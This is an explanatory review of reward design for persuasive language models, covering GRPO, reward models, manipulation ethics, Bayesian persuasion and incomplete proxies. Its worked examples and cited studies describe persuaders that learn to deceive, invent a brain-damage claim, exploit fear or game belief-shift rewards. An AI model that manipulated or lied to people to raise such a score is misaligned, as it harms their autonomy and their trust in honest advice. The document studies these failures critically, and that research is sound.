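# Reward functions for persuasive AI: ethical alignment, user receptivity and long-term impact

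## What a reward for persuasion is

Persuasion is a successful, intentional effort to influence someone's mental state through communication, while that person remains free to refuse. *Must Read* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 150 articles on computers and persuasion, starts from this working definition by the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe. Computers have been used to persuade people for decades, for instance through phone apps that encourage exercise. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have considerably expanded this use because they can hold an open conversation and fit each reply to what the person has just written.

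A developer can make such a model more persuasive by giving it instructions or by training it with a reward, a number that represents how well a conversation went. In persuasion, the number usually records whether the listener (papers often say "persuadee") changed their mind, agreed to something or gave money. The choice of number matters because training pushes the model towards whatever raises it. According to *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey of the technique, the reward essentially defines the goal of the task, and in many real-world applications no ready-made reward exists.

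### A chatbot for smokers

*A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (Ali, Mahmood and colleagues, 2025) describes MIBot, a chatbot that encourages people to stop smoking. It follows motivational interviewing, a counselling method in which the counsellor asks open questions and reflects the answers back, so that smokers find their own reasons to change. Engineers and clinicians in Toronto built it by writing and revising a long prompt for an existing model, GPT-4o. They did not train it with a reward, but their study shows how many numbers a single conversation can produce.

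Before talking to the chatbot, 106 smokers filled in a "readiness ruler", rating from 0 to 10 how important quitting was to them, how confident they were of succeeding, and how ready they were to quit right then. They filled it in again straight after the conversation and once more a week later. The team used confidence as its main measure because it best predicts quitting, and it rose by an average of 1.7 points between the first survey and the last. The chatbot may not have caused all of this rise, because there was no comparison group and the team had mostly picked people with low confidence, whose scores would tend to drift upwards anyway.

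The team also used an automated system to check each of the chatbot's utterances against the standards of motivational interviewing, and 98% passed. The system sorted the smokers' utterances into "change talk", such as plans to cut down, and "sustain talk", such as reasons why quitting is too hard. The smokers rated the chatbot's empathy, and its score was below that of typical human counsellors.

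Any of these numbers could serve as a reward. The most convenient is the belief shift, which is the listener's stated belief after the conversation minus their stated belief before it. If a smoker's readiness to quit goes from 3 to 6, the persuader (the AI system) receives a reward of 3.

### How the reward changes the model

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and scoring. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how it works for language models. The model writes replies to a set of prompts, a scorer gives each reply a number, and an optimisation program slightly adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring replies more likely. The adjusted model writes new replies and the process repeats, often over thousands of batches. Nobody has to specify the persuasive technique in advance, because the model is trained towards whatever replies score well. Many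 developers add a penalty for straying too far from the original model.

In its basic form, each adjustment is

$$\Delta\theta \propto A\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where θ is the model's weights, s is the conversation so far, a is the words the model produced, and π is the probability it gave to those words. The gradient, ∇, is the direction in which to move the weights to make the words more likely. A is the "advantage", or how much better than average the result was. When A is negative, the same step makes the words less likely.

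To compute an advantage, the developer needs an average to compare with. Some older methods train an extra model to predict it. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics, introduced a cheaper method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. The model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's reward r is compared with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

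A real smoker cannot have the same first conversation four times, so developers can use a simulated listener, a language model that plays the smoker and starts afresh for each attempt. MIBot's designers tried out their prompts on a simulated smoker with a backstory. Suppose a simulated smoker starts each of four attempts with a readiness of 3, and the attempts go as follows.

| Attempt | What the persuader does | Readiness | Reward | Advantage |
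|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lecture | Recites a long list of health risks | 3 → 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Quit date | Proposes a date to quit in its second message | 3 → 4 | 1 | −1 |
| Open questions | Asks what she dislikes about smoking and builds on her answers | 3 → 6 | 3 | +1 |
| False alarm | Claims that one puff can cause instant, irreversible brain damage | 3 → 6 | 3 | +1 |

The average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, which gives the advantages in the last column. Training now makes the open questions and the false alarm more likely by the same amount.

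As *VeriGate* (2026) points out, GRPO also gives every step in an attempt the same advantage when the only score is a final one, so the brain-damage claim gets the same credit as the friendly greeting before it. If all four attempts had ended at 6, every advantage would have been zero, and the model would have learned nothing from the group, however different the four conversations were.

### Outcome rewards, process rewards and reward models

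The reward in the table is an outcome reward, which depends only on how the conversation ended. A process reward scores steps along the way, usually turn by turn. For the smoking chatbot, a developer could check each message for false statements and subtract a point at the turn where the brain-damage claim appears. GRPO can use process rewards too. Lambert explains that the advantage at a given step is then the sum of the normalised rewards for the steps that follow.

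Scoring the process does not by itself make persuasion more honest. If the developer scores each turn by how far it raises the smoker's readiness, the false alarm may well score highest. A careful marker can usually tell whether a step in mathematics is right, but a turn in a persuasive conversation has no correct answer to check it against, so somebody has to decide what a good one looks like. Past projects have decided this in quite different ways. Bozdag and colleagues describe a 2022 system by Samad and colleagues, trained on conversations about donating to charity, whose reward penalized repetition and wandering off topic and encouraged emotional engagement and a suitable choice of strategy.

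Asking a person to score every reply would be slow and expensive, so developers often train a reward model, a second model that predicts the score. In the most common design, which Lambert describes in detail, people look at pairs of replies and pick the better one. The reward model learns to give each reply a single number r, such that

$$P(\text{reply 1 preferred to reply 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

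If clinicians compared two messages written for a smoker and the reward model scored them 2 and 1, it would predict that a clinician prefers the higher-scoring message about 73% of the time. The clinicians may have considered accuracy, warmth and timing, but each message gets only a single score. Lambert adds that people's preferences change over time, whereas the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a stable reward.

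All of these scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what the designer cares about. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model raises the proxy in a way that defeats the real goal. The false alarm is a made-up example, but there are real ones. Bozdag and colleagues recount that in 2017 Lewis and colleagues rewarded bargaining programs for the deals they struck, and the programs learned to deceive. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) reports misaligned shortcuts in language models rewarded for belief shift.

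### Three things the score leaves out

Bozdag and colleagues end their discussion of reinforcement learning by calling for reward functions that better capture the finer points of good persuasion, such as "ethical alignment, user receptivity, and long-term impact". The sentence doesn't define these qualities. It appears word for word in their revised manuscript of March 2026, and they published the survey in *ACM Computing Surveys* the same year.

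Ethical alignment is the degree to which the means and aims of persuasion meet a stated standard of acceptable influence. The standard must be stated because a developer cannot reward compliance with one that nobody has written down. The survey prints three sample messages against smoking. One gives medical reasons to quit, another dwells on the pain that the smoker's illness would cause their family, and the last contains the false claim about brain damage. Almost any standard would reject the false claim. The message about the family is harder to judge because the danger is real but the message works through fear and guilt.

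Receptivity is how open and able a person is, at a given moment, to take in and use an attempt at influence. It can change within a conversation. MIBot's clinicians found that planning too early can drive smokers away from change, so the prompt tells the chatbot to wait until sustain talk (the smoker's arguments against changing) has subsided. Receptivity is also different from being easy to sway. A frightened or exhausted smoker may agree to anything, and a reward for finding such moments would train the persuader to exploit them.

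Long-term impact means effects on a person's beliefs, behaviour or welfare weeks or more after the conversation. A score taken when the conversation ends doesn't measure these effects, and MIBot's follow-up survey a week later only begins to measure them.

At least one reinforcement-learning system for smokers has tried to account for a person's state and for what comes later. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2022), in *Addressing people's current and future states in a reinforcement learning algorithm*, built a virtual coach that suggested small preparatory activities, such as writing down and ranking one's reasons for quitting. Before each suggestion, the coach asked about the person's capability, opportunity and motivation, and reduced the answers to three yes-or-no features. It then picked one of four kinds of persuasive message or none at all. Two to five days later the person reported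 their effort, e, on a scale from 0 to 10, and the coach turned it into a reward by comparing it with the average effort, ē:

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 + \dfrac{e}{\bar{e}} & \text{if } e < \bar{e} \\[2ex] 1 - \dfrac{10 - e}{10 - \bar{e}} & \text{if } e > \bar{e} \\[2ex] 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With an average effort of 6, someone who reports 8 earns the coach 0.5, and someone who reports 3 costs it 0.5.

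The fuller versions of the coach chose the message with the highest expected total of present and future rewards. They multiplied each future reward by 0.85 for every session it was away, so effort four sessions later counted for about half. Albers and colleagues favoured the near future because a failed attempt to persuade people could make them less receptive to the next one or lead them to drop out. They tested versions of the coach on more than 500 people over five sessions, and their findings suggest that taking account of states, future states and similar users helps, especially in later sessions. The reward was still a fairly distant proxy for quitting, since it measured self-reported effort on preparatory tasks.

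The open questions and the false alarm earned the same reward, but a real smoker could respond to them differently. In this example, she has just come off a night shift and has failed to quit twice before. With the open questions, the persuader asks whether this is a good time, says nothing untrue, and waits for her to bring up a plan. With the false alarm, it talks over her objections and frightens her with an invented fact. She rates her readiness at 6 both times. A month after the open questions, she has seen her doctor and set a date. A month after the false alarm, she has looked up the claim, found that it was false, and stopped trusting health advice from chatbots. Both conversations produce a belief shift of 3, although they differ in ethical alignment, receptivity and long-term impact.

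The lie might just as easily have scared her into quitting for good, and the effect of the honest conversation might have faded within a fortnight. A developer therefore cannot measure one of the three qualities and assume the others will follow. Receptivity and long-term impact can also conflict. Albers, Neerincx and Brinkman (2025), in *Reinforcement learning for proposing smoking cessation activities that build competencies*, note that clients may not be motivated to do the activities health experts recommend, while the activities clients would devise themselves may not build all the skills they need.

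### Who wants such rewards

Health is the easiest case, because the smoker and the people running the chatbot usually want the same thing. Charity fundraising is fairly similar. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (2026) trained a fundraising persuader on a reward that combined the listener's intention to give, the donation itself, and whether the listener changed their mind after agreeing. Including the last part reduced retractions, though the donors were simulated. Bozdag and colleagues see an underexplored opportunity for persuasion to support learning.

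Sales is a harder case because the seller can gain from a purchase that the buyer later regrets. *PersuaRL* (2026), a system for selling insurance, uses several rewards on the premise that no single metric captures persuasive effectiveness. These include how well a reply fits the customer's intent and the conversation so far, and an AI judge's rating of persuasiveness, negotiation and engagement. None of these depends on whether the customer later regrets buying the policy.

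Political campaigns also stand to gain from persuasive models, and the stakes have risen in the past few years because the strongest models now rival human persuaders. A reward for long-term impact is hardest to define in politics because a campaign and a voter may disagree about which change of mind would be an improvement, whereas nearly everyone agrees that a smoker who quits is better off. Following the voter for years would not settle whether the reward should be positive or negative.

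## Ethical analysis: what counts as acceptable persuasion

Almost anyone would object to a chatbot that frightens a smoker with an invented story about brain damage, but their reasons might differ. The story is false. It could harm her, for instance if she stops trusting true health advice. She would probably be angry when she found out. And she came for help with quitting and had not agreed to be lied to. Each objection corresponds to a standard that a developer could write down and try to score: fair means, benefit to the listener, endorsement by the listener once she learns how the persuader influenced her, and consent or disclosure. An outright lie tends to fail most of these standards, but many other messages pass some and fail others, and then the developer has to decide which standard matters.

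### Fair means

Under a standard of fair means, a persuader may give people reasons but may not trick them or bypass their judgement. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) make this distinction for language models in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*. They define rational persuasion as output likely to change what people do, believe or prefer by giving them relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation is output likely to do the same by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. They admit that the two are hard to separate in practice. For example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and shame a client about their body in the same conversation.

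Philosophers have no agreed definition of manipulation either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three groups. The first defines manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. Read literally, this definition covers little beyond hypnosis and subliminal advertising, but a looser reading covers every appeal to emotion, including graphic warnings about smoking. The second defines it as trickery that induces a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention, which leaves out nagging and peer pressure. The third defines it as pressure short of coercion, such as when a doctor lets a patient know that the doctor will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. This definition leaves out tricks that involve no pressure.

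*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) argues that manipulation is hidden influence. In its example, you plan an evening of martinis, and your friends, who know you worry about your weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol for you to see. The articles are true and you drink less, as you think you should. Susser and colleagues still call this manipulation because your friends secretly steered your decision. A scorer reading the articles would find nothing wrong with them. To apply this account, the scorer would have to know whether the listener understood who was influencing her and why.

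A developer may not need a full definition of acceptable persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues list specific manipulative tactics, such as fearmongering, gaslighting, false claims of expertise and cherry-picking, and a scorer can look for each of these in a transcript. The scorer also needs the relevant facts, including any the persuader left out, and some knowledge of the listener. For example, if the persuader overwhelms a smoker with technical terms she can't follow, El-Sayed and colleagues count that as manipulation disguised as rational persuasion.

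Fact-checkers could judge a message's claims, and trained classifiers could flag manipulative tactics. Jigsaw, a Google unit, has built classifiers for fearmongering, scapegoating and alienation, and El-Sayed and colleagues suggest using such classifiers as reward models. They are less confident about ordinary human raters, who may not notice manipulation that works unconsciously and may even rate it higher, as with flattery. Susser and colleagues note that, strictly speaking, manipulation has only happened if it worked, which can be very difficult to establish. They therefore judge a practice by whether a reasonable person would expect it to manipulate. A developer who uses this test can score a message before anyone has read it.

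Philosophers also disagree about how bad manipulation is, and this affects how the reward should be calculated. If manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences, the developer should discard any conversation that contains it. Few philosophers go that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and whose friend manipulates her into staying away. An absolute ban seems to get this case wrong. A more moderate view, which translates naturally into a penalty in the reward, is that manipulation always counts against an action but other considerations can outweigh it.

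The size of the penalty matters. In the earlier group of four smoking conversations, the rewards were 1, 1, 3 and 3, and the false alarm earned one of the 3s. If the developer subtracts a penalty p from it, training makes the false alarm less likely only when its reward falls below the group's average:

$$3 - p < \frac{1 + 1 + 3 + (3 - p)}{4} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p > \tfrac{4}{3}$$

With a penalty of 1, the false alarm still has an advantage of about +0.3, so the persuader learns to lie more. If the honest open questions had also earned only 1, the penalty would have to exceed 2 to discourage the lie. A fixed penalty can therefore discourage lying in one group of attempts but not in another, and it is weakest when honest persuasion isn't working.

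### Benefit to the listener

A developer could judge persuasion only by whether it leaves the listener better off. El-Sayed and colleagues distinguish harm from the process of persuasion from harm caused by its outcome. In their view, process harm comes only from manipulative elements, but outcome harm can follow from rational persuasion too. For example, an AI system might use sound arguments to persuade someone to eat more healthily, and that person might then develop an eating disorder.

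In *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) point to the Belmont Report of 1978, a statement of ethical principles for the behavioural sciences, as a starting point for AI that tries to influence behaviour. The report's principles include respect for personal autonomy and the requirement that benefits outweigh risks.

To score benefit, somebody has to observe what happened to the listener afterwards and estimate what would have happened without the conversation. For a smoker, clinicians could do this with medical records and a comparison group. It is harder when the same advice helps one person and hurts another. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of an AI system that encourages calorie counting, which may help one person reach a healthy weight but endanger another who is already underweight. This is one reason they focus on the process of persuasion.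 They also think people are more likely to agree that manipulation is wrong than to agree on which outcomes are harmful.

A test that judges persuasion by its benefit to the user wrongly approves of lies that work. A smoker who quits because of a lie about brain damage is healthier, so the lie gets full marks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, few if any people defend the view that manipulation is wrong only when it harms its target.

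Another question is whose idea of benefit counts. Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, imagines a cafeteria customer called Jane who picks cream cake over fruit. A dietician would score her choice as a mistake, but Jane might reply that she gets a lot of pleasure from cake and that living to a great age doesn't appeal to her.

### Endorsement by the listener

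In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein wrote that nudges should make people "better off, as judged by themselves". A nudge changes how a choice is presented, for instance by putting fruit at eye level, without removing options or significantly changing their cost.

Sugden objects that this phrase has two meanings. It could mean what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Nobody can observe those choices, so in practice the expert decides what they would be. Sugden points out that Thaler and Sunstein don't identify particular errors of reasoning behind obesity, but infer from its harms that people must be making errors.

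The phrase could also refer to what people accept but fail to act on. Thaler once took a bowl of cashew nuts away from dinner guests who were spoiling their appetites, and they thanked him. Sugden agrees such people want the nudge, but suspects they are much rarer than Thaler and Sunstein suppose. A man who has eaten a high-fat diet for years and thinks it sensible is not failing by his own standards.

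Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, replies with a series of cases. Luke wants to take his heart medicine but forgets, and is glad of his doctor's text messages. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, quits after seeing graphic images on cigarette packets, and is glad too. Sunstein thinks such cases are common. When he asked about 200 people online whether they had any self-control issues, 70% said yes.

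The test works less well in other cases. Thomas is unsure about an operation. He will have it if his doctor stresses what he could lose by refusing, or refuse it if the doctor stresses what he could lose by having it, and he will be equally content either way. Sunstein concedes that the test can't show which advice is better and that someone has to look directly at Thomas's welfare.

In his rejoinder, *Better off, as judged by themselves*, Sugden (2017) doubts that Thomas's contentment would last. Thomas approves while he sees the operation as his doctor framed it. If he reads a website with the opposite emphasis just before surgery, he may wish he had chosen differently. Sugden also notes that Sunstein's survey question began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. He would rather count how many people use tools that restrict their own behaviour. At one British betting firm with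 2.7 million online users, gamblers used a "panic button" to lock themselves out of about 3,000 accounts a week, or roughly one user in 900.

None of these cases includes a step where someone explains the influence to the listener and asks whether she approves of it. The work of Susser and colleagues gives a reason to add one, since you might be happy to have skipped the martinis until you learned why the articles had appeared. A scorer would have to tell the smoker what the chatbot did and then ask whether she still approves. Only she can answer, but the wording of the question will affect her answer, so someone other than the persuader should write it. Sugden's point about framing is a reason to ask more than once. Even then, the standard gives the wrong result in Thomas's case, because he might approve of either piece of advice after a full explanation. A persuader could also earn endorsement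 by changing the preferences people use to judge it.

### Consent and disclosure

Users endorse persuasion after the conversation, but they have to consent to it beforehand. Medical ethics has a long tradition of informed consent, and most medical ethicists hold that manipulation makes consent invalid. El-Sayed and colleagues mention educational coaching and weight management as services where customers willingly submit to persuasion, and argue that users should be able to say how much influence they want.

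Sunstein has asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues think not, because an ordinary person can see that the health authorities want to discourage smoking with information, fear and disgust. But if it turned out that the alcohol industry had paid for the warnings to push smokers towards drink, people would rightly feel manipulated. A persuader therefore has to be open about who wants the change and why, and give a rough idea of the method.

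Disclosure is one of the easier standards to score, because an auditor could check from the records what the listener saw before the conversation, and a short question could test whether she understood it. But disclosure can conflict with a reward for belief shift. In a 2023 study by Karinshak and colleagues, readers often found AI-written pro-vaccination messages more persuasive than human-written ones, except when a label said that an AI had written them. If simulated listeners react the same way, a persuader rewarded for shifting their beliefs would learn to avoid the label.

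Disclosure is a poor test of manipulation when the pressure is open. A teenager who nags for a phone and friends who push someone to smoke hide nothing, but most people would call both manipulative. Susser and colleagues accept that such pressure isn't manipulation, since the target can see it and weigh it up. A developer who agreed would have to allow a chatbot to nag a smoker every hour, as long as it announced this first.

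### Four messages to a smoker

The standards are easier to compare on a single case. Suppose a smoker signs up for a chatbot after reading that it is an AI system and will try to persuade her to quit. It could send her any of four messages:

- *A true statistic.* The share of long-term smokers who die of a smoking-related illness, with the source.
- *A selective statistic.* The success rate from the best trial of a nicotine patch, with no mention of several trials that found a smaller effect.
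- *A fear appeal.* An accurate but harrowing description of a parent dying of lung cancer in front of their children.
- *A false claim.* The invented warning about brain damage.

To keep the comparison simple, suppose that she would quit for good after any of them.

| Message | Fair means | Benefit | Endorsement once told | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True statistic | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
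| Selective statistic | Fail | Pass | Uncertain | Probably fail |
| Fear appeal | Disputed | Pass | Probably pass | Depends on what she agreed to |
| False claim | Fail | Pass | Probably fail | Fail |

Every message passes in the benefit column because she quits each time. If she relapsed each time, the true statistic would fail along with the lie. Benefit depends on the outcome, so it can distinguish these messages only if they affect her differently.

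The selective statistic is true, but it fails on fair means because cherry-picking, as El-Sayed and colleagues describe it, draws attention away from facts that may matter more. If she learned about the other trials, she might not mind, since the patch worked for her, or she might feel cheated. She agreed to persuasion, but probably assumed that she would get a fair summary of the evidence.

Even citing the true statistic involves some selection, since the chatbot could have talked about money or about how many people manage to quit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this worry about nutrition labels, which may lead people to choose food for health instead of taste. Because someone always has to choose what to mention, some defenders of nudging conclude that choosing deliberately can't be manipulative. The encyclopedia has a good reply. Passengers on a crowded train can't avoid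 bumping into each other, but that doesn't entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door. A persuader trained on belief shift is in a position similar to the applicant's, because training keeps whichever true facts and framings move people most.

Experts disagree about fear appeals. El-Sayed and colleagues list stirring up negative emotions among manipulative strategies, but they define fearmongering as exaggerating or inventing dangers, and the danger of smoking is real. According to the encyclopedia, graphic warnings about smoking aren't obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. Sunstein's Ted was glad of them. But a smoker who agreed to facts and encouragement might reasonably say that she never agreed to be frightened. Before a developer can score fear appeals automatically, someone has to decide whether they are acceptable, and a classifier will then apply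 that decision to millions of conversations.

### Turning written rules into scores

Lawmakers and AI companies have had to write rules before philosophers agreed. In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted a draft ban on manipulative systems as part of the EU's proposed AI Act (quoted in El-Sayed and colleagues). The ban would have applied only when several conditions were all met.

| Condition in the 2023 draft | What a scorer would need |
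|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | The messages, and evidence of purpose |
| It appreciably impairs the person's ability to make an informed decision | A test of what the person understood |
| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | A comparison group |
| The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | A follow-up study or a forecast |

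A classifier reading transcripts could help with the first row and little else. The combination of conditions also makes the draft a poor basis for a reward. A lie that leads someone to quit smoking does no significant harm, so the draft wouldn't have banned it, and a reward built on the draft would treat it the same as the true statistic. The law was meant to stop the worst conduct, so this isn't a flaw in it. But a persuader could comply with such a ban and still fail every standard except benefit.

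The word "purposefully" is also hard to apply. A persuasive AI that learned fearmongering by trial and error may have no purpose, and its developer may not have foreseen the result. Susser and colleagues hold that manipulation must be intentional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes other philosophers who would call an algorithm manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulation. Developers can avoid this dispute during training by penalising the message regardless of the intent behind it.

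AI companies' usage policies have mostly concerned outcomes. For example, when El-Sayed and colleagues reviewed them in 2024, the policies prohibited content that might encourage self-harm, regardless of how the model encouraged it. The reviewers wanted companies to add rules about process. Companies can already train models on such rules using constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which people write a list of principles and a language model uses the list to criticise and revise replies and to provide feedback for training.

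How well this would work depends on the rule. "Do not state falsehoods" is fairly easy to score where the facts are known. "Do not exploit fear" requires the judging model to assess whether the fear is proportionate to the danger. "Respect the user's autonomy" could be interpreted using any of the accounts of manipulation above, so two judging models could apply it in opposite ways. For a rule about consent, the judging model would need a record of what the user saw before the conversation started, which the reply doesn't contain.

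### Whether to optimise persuasion at all

Some objections to rewarding persuasion would remain even if all this scoring worked. The philosopher Claudia Mills, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason may work as well as a good one. This fairly describes training on belief shift, where the quality of a reason matters only if it affects the score. Michael Klenk defines manipulation as influencing people without regard to whether the method shows them reasons for what they are to do or believe. By that definition, a persuader rewarded only for belief shift manipulates people even when its claims are true. A penalty for false claims would discourage some methods, but the system would still choose among the rest by how much they shift belief.

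Chatbots also raise practical worries because they can adjust their strategy with every reply and work gradually over long conversations, very few of which humans review.

The usual reply is that AI systems influence people whether or not anyone trains them to. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after talking for six weeks with a chatbot that reportedly encouraged him, although nobody had designed it to persuade. In a 2024 study by Potter and colleagues, likely voters changed their opinions after talking with a language model that nobody had instructed to persuade them.

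*I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2025) offers an explanation of persuasion based on Jürgen Habermas's theory of communicative action, which concerns how people use language to reach shared understanding and cooperate. On this view, a message can express trust, offer support or signal similarity as well as make an argument, and these social signals help change minds. Dönmez and Falenska had three language models reply to posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. They then used classifiers to look for nine kinds of social signal in the models' replies and in human replies that had changed the poster's mind.

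Nearly all the models' replies expressed trust, often with a phrase such as "I understand your perspective", but trust was the second rarest signal in the successful human replies. About 23% of human comments contained none of the nine signals, while every model reply contained at least one and some had six. In 83% of comparisons, crowdworkers judged the model's reply more likely than the human one to change the poster's view.

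Dönmez and Falenska attribute this to training on human preferences, which rewards replies that people like. That is plausible, but they compared finished models with people, so the study can't show how much the training contributed. The models were also old and small (Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5), the prompt asked them to change the poster's view, and the 83% measures what onlookers expected, not actual changes of mind. Still, the finding suggests that not rewarding persuasion may not be enough to avoid the problem. El-Sayed and colleagues would see a risk of deception even in "I understand your perspective", because they hold that an AI system has no mental states and so doesn't understand in the way the phrase suggests.

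The reply shows that developers should measure influence in every chatbot, but not that they should reward it. A developer could train a health chatbot to be accurate and useful, penalise manipulative tactics, and give it no reward for changing anyone's mind. That chatbot might be worse at helping people who want to be persuaded. Marcia Baron, another philosopher the encyclopedia discusses, treats manipulativeness as one extreme and failing to offer helpful advice as the opposite extreme.

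Rewarding an AI for persuading someone is easiest to justify when that person chose the goal. If a patient already wants to take his heart medicine, a system rewarded each time he remembers is helping him do what he wants. But a system rewarded only for the pills he takes could learn to frighten him into taking them. The reward is much harder to justify when a political campaign chooses the goal and the voter has never agreed to it.

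## Formal results on outcome rewards and long horizons

A ban on lying is probably the easiest ethical rule to add to a persuader's reward, but a persuader that never lies can still choose which truths to look for and pass on. An economic model shows how much the persuader can gain from that choice.

### A prosecutor who never lies

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict every defendant. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge cares only about reaching the right verdict, so she convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, for example which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. The judge knows how he designed the investigation, and the law requires him to report its full outcome.

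With no evidence, the judge acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time. With a perfect investigation, she convicts 30% of defendants and is always right. The prosecutor's best investigation lies in between. It incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

| Result of the investigation | Guilty | Innocent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
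| Points to guilt | 30 | 30 | Convict all 60 |
| Points to innocence | 0 | 40 | Acquit all 40 |

When the result points to guilt, the judge's belief in guilt rises just far enough for her to convict:

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{result}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \frac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

The prosecutor wins 60 convictions out of 100 defendants, although everyone knows that only 30 are guilty. The judge is right about the 30 guilty defendants and the 40 she acquits, so she is right 70% of the time, the same as if she had heard no evidence. The prosecutor incriminates innocent people until the judge is indifferent between convicting and acquitting, so the evidence doesn't improve her decisions. A stricter judge, who convicted only when she was 90% sure, would be better protected. The prosecutor would then win about 33 convictions, about three of them of innocent people.

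Banning lies therefore doesn't make persuasion serve the listener. Kamenica and Gentzkow give the example of tobacco companies, which commission outside studies on the health effects of smoking and can limit how precise those studies are. The problem comes from the conflict of interest between persuader and listener. Gan, Majumdar and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* that a persuader whose goals fully match the listener's should reveal the truth. Rewarding agreement creates a conflict even in a well-meant chatbot, because the chatbot gets the same reward for talking a smoker into a treatment whether or not the treatment suits her.

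In this model, a rational listener's final beliefs must average out to what she believed at the start. The judge ends up at 0% in 40 cases and at 50% in 60 cases, which averages to her initial 30%. Her average belief shift is therefore zero, and no honest investigation could change that. The prosecutor gains only because a conviction depends on crossing a threshold, as a purchase or a donation usually does. So if a persuader achieves a positive average belief shift across many claims, at least one of the model's assumptions has failed. The failure may be harmless, as when smokers underestimate a risk and the persuader corrects them. Or the listeners may reason poorly, or may not know how the persuader selects its facts.

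That last assumption is the least realistic one for chatbots. *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* (Kamenica, 2019) defends it with cases such as a school whose grading policy is public. A trained chatbot also applies one policy to many people, but hardly any of them could find out what it is. If the judge wrongly believed that the investigation was reliable, the prosecutor could run one that always pointed to guilt and truthfully report the result. He would win 100 convictions, and she would be right only 30% of the time.

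*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) turns this theory into a training reward. The reward is the persuader's own payoff from the listener's final choice, minus the payoff it could expect without sending a message. It doesn't include the listener's payoff.

### Rewards that leave something out

A developer could add the listener's interests to the reward, but would probably forget or be unable to measure some of them. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the effects of such omissions. A person values L different attributes of the world, and more of each is always better. Resources are limited, so the person can't have unlimited amounts of everything. A machine keeps increasing a proxy reward that covers only some of the attributes, as far as possible.

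Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a platform that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. A balanced platform can have 5 of each, for a total of 20. If the proxy covers only revenue and engagement, and the other two can't fall below zero, a system that maximizes it gets about 7.1 of each and none of the others, for a total of about 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, total value rises at first and then falls, whichever two attributes the proxy covers.

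Their main theorem generalises this. It assumes, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. This assumption holds, for instance, if each attribute matters less and less, relative to the resources it takes, as the person gets more of it. For any level of value, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy to the end leaves the person at or below that level if an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

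For a persuader, the omitted attributes might be the listener's understanding or her trust in health advice. The theorem gives a reason to expect these to decline if they compete with belief shift for something scarce, such as the listener's attention. It doesn't show that they will, since honest arguments might also be the most persuasive ones, leaving little to trade away. The model also doesn't include a readiness scale that stops at 10, where a persuader has nothing more to gain. Developers can stop training early, too. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper among works on limiting how hard a system optimises.

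Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two solutions. If the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is a real gain, but the designer has to protect a long list of things nobody has written down. Alternatively, people can keep revising the proxy to cover whatever matters most at that moment. This guarantees improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources, moves slowly enough for people to react, and doesn't interfere with their ability to revise the proxy. The last condition is hard to meet for a system trained to change people's minds.

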